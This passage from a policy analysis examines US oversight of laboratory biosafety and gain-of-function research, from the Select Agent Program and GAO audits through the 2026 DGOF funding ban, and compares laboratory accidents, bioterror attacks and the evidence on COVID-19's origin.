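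The audits show that agencies were usually willing to run existing programs better, but the White House would not make anyone responsible for all of them. Denigan-Macauley told Congress in November 2017 that the government still had no single body to do what GAO had asked for in 2009.

### Security rules that did the work of safety rules

The Select Agent Program is good evidence that Congress gave more legal force to stopping thieves and terrorists than to preventing accidents, but weaker evidence that accidents went unregulated. A law against bioterrorism required laboratories to write biosafety plans, train staff and report exposures, and it gave inspectors a reason to apply an otherwise voluntary safety manual. The law probably gave researchers working with anthrax better protection from accidents. CDC used the number of laboratory-acquired infections as one measure of the program's performance.

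This protection was incomplete where inspectors had to divide their time between safety and security. Experts told GAO in 2017 that the program had historically put security first. Inspectors counted vials and spent hours reconciling names across records, such as "Rob" in one and "Robert" in another. Yet the recent high-profile incidents had all concerned safety, and nobody had reported a theft since reporting became compulsory in 2003.

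The absence of reported thefts could mean that the danger was small, that the controls worked, or that thefts went unnoticed. Experts pointed out that someone could take a little material from a vial and grow more without changing the count, which would make counting vials poor security as well as a distraction from safety.

APHIS officials gave two reasons for the emphasis on security. First, the program had a mandate to focus on security and might drift from its original goals if it moved too far toward safety. Second, an inspector can easily see whether a door has a lock but not whether people work safely when nobody is watching. Only the mandate supports the priority claim. Because safe conduct is hard to measure, inspectors would tend to focus on locks and inventories even if Congress had worried equally about accidents and attacks.

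Security rules made safety worse in one respect. The program withheld details of accidents and violations because they might help an attacker, and federal law protected much of this information from public requests. Many laboratory representatives wanted to learn more from each other's mistakes. In 2018 CDC and APHIS agreed to tell registered laboratories about common equipment failures and violations and their causes.

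The security rules were not uniformly strict either. In 2008 GAO examined the perimeters of five level 4 laboratories and found serious weaknesses at two, although CDC had approved both under the Select Agent Program, which is based on a law written in response to terrorism. The other three were well protected because the agencies that owned or controlled them had imposed further requirements.

These findings partly support the first part of the priority claim. Congress created binding national rules for pathogens that an enemy might use, and applied safety requirements only to those pathogens. For other pathogens, the most developed safety rules were conditions on NIH grants. The rules differed more between listed and unlisted pathogens than between security and safety within a registered laboratory.

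### One agency or several

The argument for an independent regulator starts with CDC and APHIS both owning laboratories that their own program inspects. They had agreed to inspect each other's laboratories, and in March 2015 they agreed that CDC would lead inspections of all laboratories owned by the Agriculture Department. APHIS still led at least three of those inspections that year, and its officials said they had overlooked the agreement.

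Enforcement raised similar doubts. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, an August 2016 audit of failures to inactivate pathogens, found that the program had referred various laboratories to investigators but had not referred two 2014 incidents at the health department, which includes CDC. Between 2003 and 2016 the program suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory. The numbers are too small to tell whether this reflects favoritism or fewer serious violations at federal laboratories.

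Supporters of an independent agency can point to Britain, where the general workplace safety regulator oversees laboratories and owns none of those it inspects. Such an agency could also count laboratories and consider their combined risk. CDC and APHIS chose a more modest reform. They commissioned an outside review, completed in 2019, and changed reporting lines, but did not move the program.

Laboratory representatives complained more about delay and paperwork than about conflicts of interest. Approval for a major change to a facility could take a year or more, and one laboratory lost a grant while it waited. In 2016, CDC took up to 224 working days to issue an inspection report, against a target of 30. Several representatives said that inspectors had demanded their own idea of best practice, whether or not the regulations required it. A scientist with this experience has reason to fear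 a central regulator with wider powers.

There are also practical arguments for leaving the inspectors inside CDC and APHIS. Inspectors there can consult specialists in unusual techniques, and CDC officials said that being in an office for emergency preparedness helped them respond quickly to the Dugway discovery. Organisms and procedures also vary so much that detailed national rules could fit some laboratories badly. *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* (Lingenfelter, 2026) proposes a common way of assessing risk in place of a single set of instructions, so that comparable risks receive comparable oversight wherever the work takes place.

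A shortage of staff caused part of the delay, which weakens the complaints about it as an argument against centralization. APHIS had seven inspectors in 2015, and CDC still had seven vacancies among 51 positions in August 2017. A new agency might be faster than the existing program, but only if it had enough inspectors.

Independence and coverage are also separate problems. An independent agency that enforced the existing list would still not have supervised the tuberculosis company, and Congress could have told CDC to supervise every dangerous pathogen without creating a new agency. Coverage was the larger gap in preventing accidents. The objection about burden is also strongest against wider coverage, because the rules would then apply to many laboratories whose work poses little danger to anyone outside.

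### The draft NIH policy of 2026

NIH has proposed to widen coverage without a new agency. It began overhauling its biosafety rules in September 2025 (NIH 2025) and published a draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) on August 19, 2026. The policy would replace the NIH Guidelines and apply to laboratory research on all "biohazards" with a known or potential risk to human health. These include unmodified bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites that cause human disease, as well as toxins, prions and genetically modified organisms other than plants. The policy would cover all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects NIH did not fund.

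| Laboratory | Select Agent Program | Current NIH Guidelines | Draft NIH policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company without NIH money, unmodified tuberculosis | No | No | No |
| University with NIH money, unmodified tuberculosis | No | No | Yes |
| University with NIH money, genetically modified tuberculosis | No | Yes | Yes |
| University with NIH money, unmodified anthrax | Yes | No | Yes |

The draft is stricter in some respects and looser in others. According to a comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026), institutions would have to report any incident in a high-containment laboratory to NIH. They would also have to post every incident report on a public website, including reports of minor accidents that they need not send to NIH. But a single member of a biosafety committee could approve some lower-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, and institutions would need NIH's permission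 less often to relax containment.

Public reports would reverse the secrecy of the Select Agent Program and let laboratories learn from one another, but they could also make institutions less candid. In 2007, GAO listed fear of bad publicity among the suggested reasons why institutions concealed infections, and its experts thought that some personal anonymity would encourage reporting. The effect on candor may depend largely on whether the public reports identify the people involved.

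The draft concerns safety for its own sake and extends well beyond the select agent list, which weakens the idea that the American government takes biosafety seriously only as a by-product of fighting terrorism. The previous month's ban on DGOF research took a similar direction. Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the ban replaced oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with oversight based on the possible consequences of the research.

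But NIH would enforce its policy through its power over its own grants, while the select agent rules are backed by statutes with fines and prison terms. NIH would also still supervise research that it funds and research that it conducts in its own laboratories, so the policy would not provide the independence that GAO wanted. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) had scheduled the final version for that fall, and the policy would take effect six months after publication. It would not cover the tuberculosis company unless the company accepted NIH money. NIH asked the public how it might encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily.

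## How gain-of-function research came to be restricted

The ban on DGOF research followed a fifteen-year dispute that began in 2011, during which officials changed their minds about which danger mattered most. They worried first that terrorists might copy a published experiment, then that a virus might escape from an American laboratory, and later also that American money was paying for risky work in China.

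| Date | Trigger | Danger officials stressed | Measure | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | H5N1 ferret experiments | Misuse of results | Screening of "dual-use" research | Condition of federal funding |
| October 2014 | Lapses at federal laboratories, H5N1 dispute | Accident | Pause on some influenza, SARS and MERS research | Temporary, federal funding only |
| 2017 | End of the review that began with the pause | Accident and misuse | Special review before funding | Guidance that one department adopted |
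| May 2024 | COVID-19, US-funded work in Wuhan | Accident and misuse | Wider review | Condition of federal funding, due to start in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Change of president, Wuhan hypothesis | Accident and foreign research | Suspension of funding | Executive order |
| July 2026 | The 2025 order | Accident, misuse and foreign research | Ban on funding | Loss of grants, exclusion for up to five years |

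### Bird flu and the fear of publication

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. People rarely caught H5N1, and nearly always from birds, but about 60 percent of the known patients had died. The experiments pointed to mutations that might let the virus spread easily among people. Knowing these mutations could help health officials recognize a dangerous strain in nature, but it could also help someone make one.

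According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), these studies raised concerns that the virus might escape and that publishing the results might help an attacker. The second concern got more attention at first. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, asked the two journals to omit the details that would let others repeat the work. It changed its mind in March 2012, after the scientists revised their papers. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* recounts that flu researchers meanwhile stopped such experiments voluntarily and resumed them in January 2013.

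Fears about publishing dangerous research predated the ferret studies. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) describes a 2001 experiment that produced a vaccine-resistant strain of mousepox and raised the worry that terrorists might do the same with smallpox.

The government's policies of 2012 and 2014 covered "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could misapply to threaten public health or national security. The 2012 policy required federal agencies to screen their projects, and the 2014 policy required similar screening by universities and other institutions. Both applied to seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins. The 2026 ban describes its seven outcomes in almost the same words as those seven kinds of experiment, so it took much of its definition of dangerous research from policies about misuse.

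This first step fits the priority claim. Two teams had made a virus that might cause a pandemic if it leaked, but the first government-wide policy that followed focused mainly on who might copy their work.

### The lapses of 2014

In June 2014 CDC discovered that its staff had moved live anthrax bacteria, which they believed were dead, into laboratories without the right precautions. Dozens of employees may have been exposed. Within weeks, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on NIH's Maryland campus, and CDC disclosed that it had sent another federal laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill in any of these cases.

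None of the lapses involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to argue that the work was safe because only excellent laboratories did it. In October 2014 the White House science office (OSTP) paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIAID sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. The Congressional Research Service could not determine which of the 36 projects initially identified had stopped.

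The 2014 pause is good evidence against the priority claim. After accidents in its own buildings, the government restricted research it was funding, even though the accidents had hurt no one, no pandemic was under way, and officials had no foreign laboratory to blame. Still, the pause was temporary and limited to three groups of viruses, and agency heads could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

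### A review that reached few projects

In January 2017 OSTP told agencies that to resume funding they would need a special review for any project likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", roughly a germ that could already spread widely and kill many people, and that scientists had made more transmissible or more virulent. The health department, HHS, set up such a review in December 2017. No other department did, and none of them has since reported funding such research.

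By early 2022 the HHS panel had reviewed only three projects, including new flu experiments by both of the teams behind the ferret studies. The number may have been low because little research of this kind was going on, or because the agencies, which decided what to send to the panel, sent too little. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS adopt standard terms so that staff would identify such proposals consistently, and that it tell the public more about who reviewed them and how. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

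A grant for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology showed how much depended on the definition. In 2014 NIH began funding EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, to study bat coronaviruses with the institute. In one experiment, researchers put the spike proteins of eight coronaviruses, which the viruses use to attach to cells, into another bat virus. The modified viruses could infect human cells. NIH concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 review applied. Defenders argued that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not enhanced it. Critics thought both rules should have covered the experiment.

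Emails obtained by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of this research, suggest that NIH did not review the experiments closely. According to the group's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, NIH relied largely on the nonprofit's own assurances and the institute's reputation, and some committee members wrongly assumed that the experiments would not make the viruses more infectious. Even if that account is wrong, the rules are weak because they apply only to expected results, which gives a good deal of power to whoever writes down the expectation.

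### COVID-19 and the Wuhan hypothesis

The advisory board had begun discussing tighter rules in January 2020 but set the work aside so its members could deal with the pandemic. It delivered its proposals three years later. By then, as Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the New York Times, critics saw COVID-19 as a reason to oversee a broader set of viruses, because it had caused enormous damage while killing only a tiny fraction of the people it infected.

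The pandemic also turned a technical dispute into a partisan one. The origin of the virus remains disputed, but the possibility of a leak from the Wuhan institute let American politicians blame a rival state and, because of the EcoHealth grant, their own health officials. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably emerged through a laboratory or research-related accident. The Democratic minority replied that the investigation had not settled the question and that a natural origin was also plausible.

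The Biden administration issued its own policy on May 6, 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) traced the rules to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) described them as an effort to prevent laboratory accidents that could start a pandemic. The policy merged the dual-use rules with the review of enhanced pathogens, covered more pathogens, and gave more attention to threats to crops and livestock. Scientists who wanted to recreate an extinct pathogen would face the closest scrutiny.

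Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He thought it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn little about individual projects. The policy was narrower than a proposal from the year before that had alarmed many scientists, and it required reviews, whereas the later policy would impose a ban. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, a year after its release, according to the U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024).

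### The order of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, the day before the Biden policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace that policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether the older rules still governed research that the Biden policy would have covered.

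In the order, Trump blamed the previous administration for lax oversight at home and for approving research money for China. Weeks earlier, the White House had replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with a page presenting a leak in Wuhan as the origin of the pandemic.

In June, NIH acted on the order by ending funding for DGOF research in countries without adequate oversight and suspending it elsewhere. NIH gave researchers until June 30, less than two weeks, to search their own projects for work it had missed, according to a notice reproduced by the University of Maine. The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Some projects concerned antibodies and had no direct connection with a live pathogen.

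Tuberculosis is a strange disease to find at the top of such a list, because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it. A private laboratory could also grow the germ that causes it without registering with anyone. The government had gone from barely supervising some tuberculosis laboratories to halting several experiments on the disease, without first adopting ordinary safety rules for both.

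The 120-day deadline passed on September 2, 2025, without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist and critic of gain-of-function research who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The order had also called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days. OSTP issued its policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, and left private research to a working group.

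### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government policy, made public on July 28, 2026, sorts research into four categories.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| DGOF research | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF research | Allowed after independent review to ensure that it is not DGOF research |
| Any life sciences research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
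| Other risky research abroad | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of local oversight |

The first two categories share seven outcomes and a test of serious harm to society, but differ in how likely an outcome must be. DGOF research seeks or achieves one of the outcomes, or carries a substantial risk of it. Potential DGOF research "could potentially result in" one, meaning that relevant experts would see a non-trivial likelihood. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

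Suppose a university scientist wants to expose tuberculosis bacteria to a new drug and see which mutations let them survive. Because she is trying to produce resistance to a treatment, the third outcome on the list, her experiment is DGOF research if the resistant bacteria could cause significant harm to society. She might reasonably conclude that they could not, since tuberculosis spreads slowly, but a cautious reviewer might answer that bacteria resistant to several drugs could cause such harm. The policy does not specify how much weight either should give to a possible new treatment.

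Before applying for funding, a researcher must attest in writing whether she thinks her experiment may qualify as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, and an official at her university must certify the application. If she thinks it may qualify, she and a university committee of at least five experts prepare a preliminary analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency then wants to fund the project, the researcher and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place. A single review body for the whole government examines the plan, ideally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, which makes the final decision.

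If a researcher later gets unexpected results and her work may have become DGOF research, she must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. This addresses a problem with the earlier rules, which depended on what scientists anticipated.

Most scientists will presumably attest that their work falls outside the definition. The review body may randomly audit up to 25 percent of these attestations each year, but if it has few staff, it could audit almost none. But a scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to payment under the federal law on false claims, so a dishonest attestation could lead to a fraud case.

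The single body partly provides the independence that GAO had wanted in laboratory oversight, because an agency would no longer judge alone the research it hoped to fund. But the funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and it only makes recommendations. It would also review individual proposals, not the combined risk of the country's laboratories.

The policy also covers the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists fear that no immune system could resist them. Purely computational research remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology.

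### Deadlines in October and November 2026

Agencies had until October 18, 2026 (90 days) to establish the review body and until November 17 (120 days) to issue guidance. An earlier passage in the same document allows 180 days for guidance, which would run until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day period.

Neither the body nor the guidance appears to have been announced by early December 2026. On September 28, before any guidance existed, the training organization CITI Program held a webinar to explain the policy, titled *Understanding the New USG Policy for High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

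The 2025 suspension stays in force until the review body and the guidance both exist, so these delays do not necessarily show a lack of concern about accidents. A laboratory that stopped work in June 2025 had been waiting about 17 months by December 2026, perhaps for permission to do an experiment that the final rules would allow. The delay burdens researchers, including those whose work NIH flagged by mistake.

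### Scientists' objections

Some of the strongest complaints are that the policy doesn't make clear what it bans. Lipsitch, who wanted tighter rules, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could implement it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". He had cautiously supported the executive order in 2025, when other experts already thought its wording was too broad. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease.

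Gronvall's claim about intent is hard to test, but the policy will probably discourage research. The scientist with the tuberculosis experiment risks five years without federal money if she wrongly decides that the policy does not apply, and months of paperwork if she wrongly decides that it does. Her safest course may be to study something else. How many scientists do so will depend on the missing guidance, particularly on whether it gives worked examples of experiments that remain allowed.

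The American Society for Microbiology objects to the ban itself, saying the policy defines the prohibited categories so broadly that shutting them down would hinder the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the government should invest in facilities and training to make the research safe (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Other specialists quoted in the trade press feared the country would be less prepared for new diseases (Martonicz, 2026, *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*).

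How much the country would lose is uncertain. GAO reviewed 18 articles and reports and interviewed eight experts. Seven agreed that this kind of research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them called the advances incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. One said scientists had used it to test quickly whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked. Another said that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear naturally. Eight people are too few to show how the field is divided, but the split suggests that the benefits are less obvious than the society's statement implies.

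Unlike the ban, Segal's alternative of better training and equipment would also reduce accidents in the far larger number of laboratories that do no DGOF research.

### Private laboratories and the Risky Research Review Act

According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all DGOF research in the United States would require a new law. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated, in a study cited by the Congressional Research Service, that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

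If a university that receives federal life sciences money used a private donation to make a flu virus more transmissible, the policy would require it to identify the project and report it to its main funding agency. The university is "strongly encouraged" to have procedures for stopping such work, but the experiment would not break the funding ban. A company without federal money would not have to report the work, although the policy warns that poor oversight may count against it if it later seeks federal funds. The select agent rules would still apply if the pathogen was on their list.

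Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly proposed an independent board to oversee high-risk life sciences research. His Risky Research Review Act, the best-known bill in this area, has a counterpart in the House. The House text, published by the Office of Rep. Morgan Griffith, defines federal funding as money that an agency awards through a grant, contract or similar agreement. The board would have power only over that money, so private laboratories would remain outside its oversight.

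The act would still give its board the power to approve funding, whereas the review body of 2026 only makes recommendations, and a later president could not abolish the board by issuing a new policy. That protection matters because one president ordered his predecessor's rules replaced the day before they were due to take effect. Members introduced the current Senate and House versions in March 2025. Neither appears to have become law, and both will expire with this Congress on January 3, 2027.

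### Does the ban refute the priority claim?

On one reading, the American government has stopped funding a class of its own research largely because the products might escape. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya announced the policy in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), calling it the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The department's joint statement described research that could threaten lives and strain the health system. The ban applies to laboratories in Maryland as well as those in Wuhan. If officials had cared only about China, they could have stopped funding work there without restricting American scientists.

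The government also acted without a confirmed accident. None of the sources that GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely come from gain-of-function research of concern, and only one of its eight experts was certain that COVID-19 had. Mirror organisms could not have caused an accident, because nobody has made any. This fits poorly with both the priority claim and the rival explanation that governments wait for warning shots. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told the Senate in 2024 that American biosafety and biosecurity policy had been evolving as new threats emerged (Wolinetz (2024)). The 2014 pause fits her description, but the inclusion of mirror life looks more like foresight.

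The other reading is that officials imposed firm restrictions on risky research only once they could associate it with an adversary. The timing supports this. Concern about accidents in American laboratories led to a temporary pause in 2014 and later a review of three projects. The administration that imposed the suspension and the ban blamed a Chinese laboratory for the pandemic, and HHS described the policy as an "America First approach" to science.

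The treatment of foreign research supports this reading better than the timing does. The policy bars domestic research only if it meets the DGOF definition, but it bars federal money for any life sciences research in a country of concern, even a harmless study of plant genes. Congress had also already put part of the foreign restriction into law in December 2022, when it stopped HHS from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries of concern. The domestic ban still rests on an executive policy.

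People who favor this reading also cite two other provisions, but these are weaker evidence because a government worried only about accidents might well have written both. One shortens the review to 30 days for work that is critical to national security. The text does not say that this faster review permits DGOF research, and research needed in a public health emergency also qualifies for it. The other provision protects the development of medical products, including countermeasures against bioterrorism, but many of these products would also help in a natural outbreak.

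The size of the pandemic makes the timing hard to interpret. COVID-19 killed millions of people, while the lapses of 2014 killed nobody, so one would expect a stronger response after 2020 even if no one had suspected China. The Biden policy is the closest comparison. It followed the same pandemic, came from an administration that had not made the Wuhan hypothesis its official position, and tightened reviews without banning anything. This suggests that blaming a foreign laboratory helped turn review into prohibition. But the two administrations also differed in how much they trusted scientists and the health agencies, and one comparison cannot separate these causes.

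The 2014 pause rules out the strongest version of the claim, that states ignore accidents from their own research unless an enemy is involved. The history is still consistent with a weaker version, that concern about accidents gains force when politicians can also blame a rival. But the EcoHealth grant complicates even this version, since much of the anger over Wuhan was directed at the American officials who had funded some of the work there.

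## Which danger was greater

Deliberate attacks may have drawn more money and stricter laws than accidents because they were the greater danger. Past harm doesn't clearly show whether they were. Apart from one state's wartime attacks, confirmed attacks and accidents killed few people, and two epidemics of disputed origin, in 1977 and 2019, could outweigh all the other cases, depending on how they began.

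### The casualty record

Williams, Lewis and colleagues, in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, review the known attacks and accidents. The main ones since 1967 that did not involve a state's weapons program are these:

| Year | Event | Kind | Infected or ill | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Marburg virus, Germany and Yugoslavia | Accident | 32 | 7 |
| 1977 | Return of H1N1 influenza | Disputed | Worldwide epidemic | Perhaps 700,000 |
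| 1978 | Smallpox, Birmingham, England | Accident | 2 | 1 |
| 1984 | Salmonella, Oregon | Attack | 751 | 0 |
| 1990s | Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | Failed attacks | None known | 0 |
| 2001 | Anthrax letters | Attack, probably by an insider | 22 | 5 |
| 2003–2004 | SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing | Accidents | 11 | 1 |
| 2019 | *Brucella*, Lanzhou, China | Accident at a vaccine plant | More than 10,000 | None reported |

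In Oregon, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars to keep voters at home during a county election. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later killed more than a dozen people with the nerve gas sarin, had plenty of money and trained scientists. Its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin still hurt nobody, as far as anyone knows.

Germs escaped in several ways in these accidents. Janet Parker, the last person known to have died of smallpox, was a medical photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory, and investigators never established how the virus reached her. One researcher in Singapore and one in Taiwan caught SARS, but neither infected anyone else. In Beijing, two laboratory workers caught it and started a small outbreak that killed the mother of one of them. In Lanzhou, an animal vaccine factory used expired disinfectant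 on its exhaust, and the wind carried *Brucella* over the neighborhood. That leak infected more than ten times as many people as the largest known bioterrorist attack.

In these cases accidents killed more people than terrorism did, though not many more. But if attacks by states are included, deliberate attacks killed more people than accidents. Japan's biological attacks in China during the Second World War killed at least tens of thousands of people, while the deadliest confirmed accident, the leak from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk, killed at least 68.

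Bioterrorism and laboratory accidents have each killed very few people in the United States in recent decades. The anthrax attacks killed five people, and a few researchers have died of laboratory infections. One was Malcolm Casadaban, a Chicago geneticist who died in 2009 from a weakened strain of plague that was exempt from the select agent rules. Recent domestic deaths alone would have given an American official little reason to put either danger first.

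The 1977 influenza could change the worldwide comparison. It is often said to have killed 700,000 people, though that estimate is rough. The virus spread mainly among people too young to have been exposed to H1N1 before it disappeared in 1957, and it was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza mutates constantly, so a virus that had been circulating for 25 years should have looked quite different. This suggests that someone had kept it frozen. According to Williams and colleagues, the leading explanations are a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial. Either would count as a research accident, although better laboratory containment would not have stopped a vaccine trial from going wrong.

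Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, led one of the two ferret experiments of 2011. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he objects to using the 1977 epidemic as evidence against modern laboratories. He points out that scientists in 1977 worked on influenza with little containment and tested live strains on people, so the epidemic does not show that a virus can escape from a modern level 3 facility. His objection is fair, but the priority claim is about how governments responded to known dangers, and by 2001 virologists had known about the odd genetics of the 1977 strain for more than twenty years.

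### What the counts leave out

The Select Agent Program counted 233 incidents of possible release or exposure in its report for 2015. A laboratory has to report when a listed agent may have left its containment or reached a worker, for example because a tube broke outside a safety cabinet. Infections are much rarer. Fouchier cites CDC figures showing that laboratories in the program reported 11 infections from 2004 to 2010, none of them with a virus.

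The 233 incidents are not a full count of accidents either, because they exclude pathogens that are not on the list and include only mistakes that laboratories notice and admit. If the number rises from one year to the next, laboratories may have become more careless, or they may be reporting their mistakes more honestly.

Many laboratory infections are probably never recorded. In late 2015, Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reviewed a federally commissioned risk study that had found no reported infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) found this hard to believe. A researcher who catches seasonal flu at work may have no symptoms or may blame a child at home, and reporting the case would only bring tedious follow-up.

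Williams and colleagues describe a more general bias in which accidents become known. Mild infections go unnoticed, and the people responsible for a large outbreak have strong reasons to hide their part. The accidents that remain on record are of middling severity, happened in relatively open countries, and involved germs that could hardly have come from anywhere but a laboratory. The 2004 Beijing outbreak fits this pattern because SARS was no longer circulating in the population, so a new case needed an explanation.

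Attacks can go unrecognized too. Health officials in Oregon at first blamed the salmonella on restaurant workers' hygiene, and learned that the cult was responsible only after it fell apart a year later. Someone who deliberately spreads a common disease might never come under suspicion. Still, accidents are probably undercounted more than attacks, because terrorists usually want attention and laboratories usually want to avoid it.

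Researchers have turned such lists into annual rates. Williams and colleagues collect estimates of 0.68 to 1 bioterrorist event, 0.21 uses of biological weapons by states, and 1.73 accidental or deliberate exposures to a pathogen per year. These rates are little help in judging which danger was greater, because the typical bioterrorist attack kills nobody and the typical laboratory infection doesn't spread beyond the worker. Almost all of the danger lies in the rare attack or infection that starts an epidemic, and COVID-19 may or may not have started that way.

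### Where COVID-19 came from

Nobody has found an animal that carried the virus before the first human cases, or shown that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the virus or a close ancestor of it. The World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favored a jump from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group said it could not properly investigate a laboratory leak or rule one out, because China had not supplied the information it had requested, including details of biosafety in Wuhan's laboratories.

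American intelligence agencies disagreed with each other. Their published positions from 2023 to January 2025 were as follows:

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Energy Department | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA (from January 2025) | Laboratory | Low |
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Natural exposure | Low |

"Confidence" here describes the quality of the information, not the probability of the conclusion. An agency with low confidence thinks its answer is more likely but has limited or questionable evidence for it. The agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon, so COVID-19 does not belong in the record of attacks, whichever answer is right.

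Politicians have since taken firmer positions than the evidence allows. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as the truth. According to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released hundreds of pages of documents in June 2026 and accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of NIAID, of steering intelligence agencies away from coronavirus research that the United States had funded. The charge concerns how officials handled the question, so even if it is right, it does not settle where the virus came from. More records may exist. In *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, Kamb (2026) reported for U.S. Right to Know in November that a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence disputed the government's claim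 that it could release no more records.

Much of the published scientific evidence for an animal origin concerns the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild mammals. In 2022 Michael Worobey and colleagues showed that the earliest known patients lived unusually close to the market, including patients with no known link to it. Jonathan Pekar and colleagues argued the same year that two early lineages of the virus came from separate jumps into people, which would be unlikely if the virus came from a laboratory. In 2024 Alexander Crits-Christoph and colleagues reported finding, in the same market samples, genetic material from the virus and from raccoon dogs, which can catch it.

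Critics answer that Chinese investigators looked hardest for patients near the market and took those samples weeks after the outbreak began. Jesse Bloom found in 2023 that samples with more raccoon dog material did not contain more virus, although they should have if infected raccoon dogs had shed the virus there. In 2024 the statisticians Dietrich Stoyan and Sung Nok Chiu argued that the map of early cases does not single out the market as the source.

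The evidence for a laboratory origin is more circumstantial. In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance and partners that included the Wuhan institute asked the Pentagon's research agency to fund inserting certain cleavage sites, which help a virus enter cells, into bat coronaviruses, but the agency refused. The COVID-19 virus has such a site and its closest known relatives do not, but other coronaviruses have evolved similar ones, and no evidence shows that anyone carried out the work. Valentin Bruttel and colleagues argued in 2022 that the spacing of certain short sequences in the genome looked like traces of laboratory assembly. Other virologists replied that the same sequences occur in natural relatives.

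Based on the published evidence, COVID-19 is more likely to have come from an animal than from a laboratory, but the evidence is not strong enough to dismiss a laboratory origin. Most experts in a 2024 survey cited by Williams and colleagues also considered an animal origin more likely, though about a fifth gave some other origin a probability above one half.

### How each answer changes the comparison

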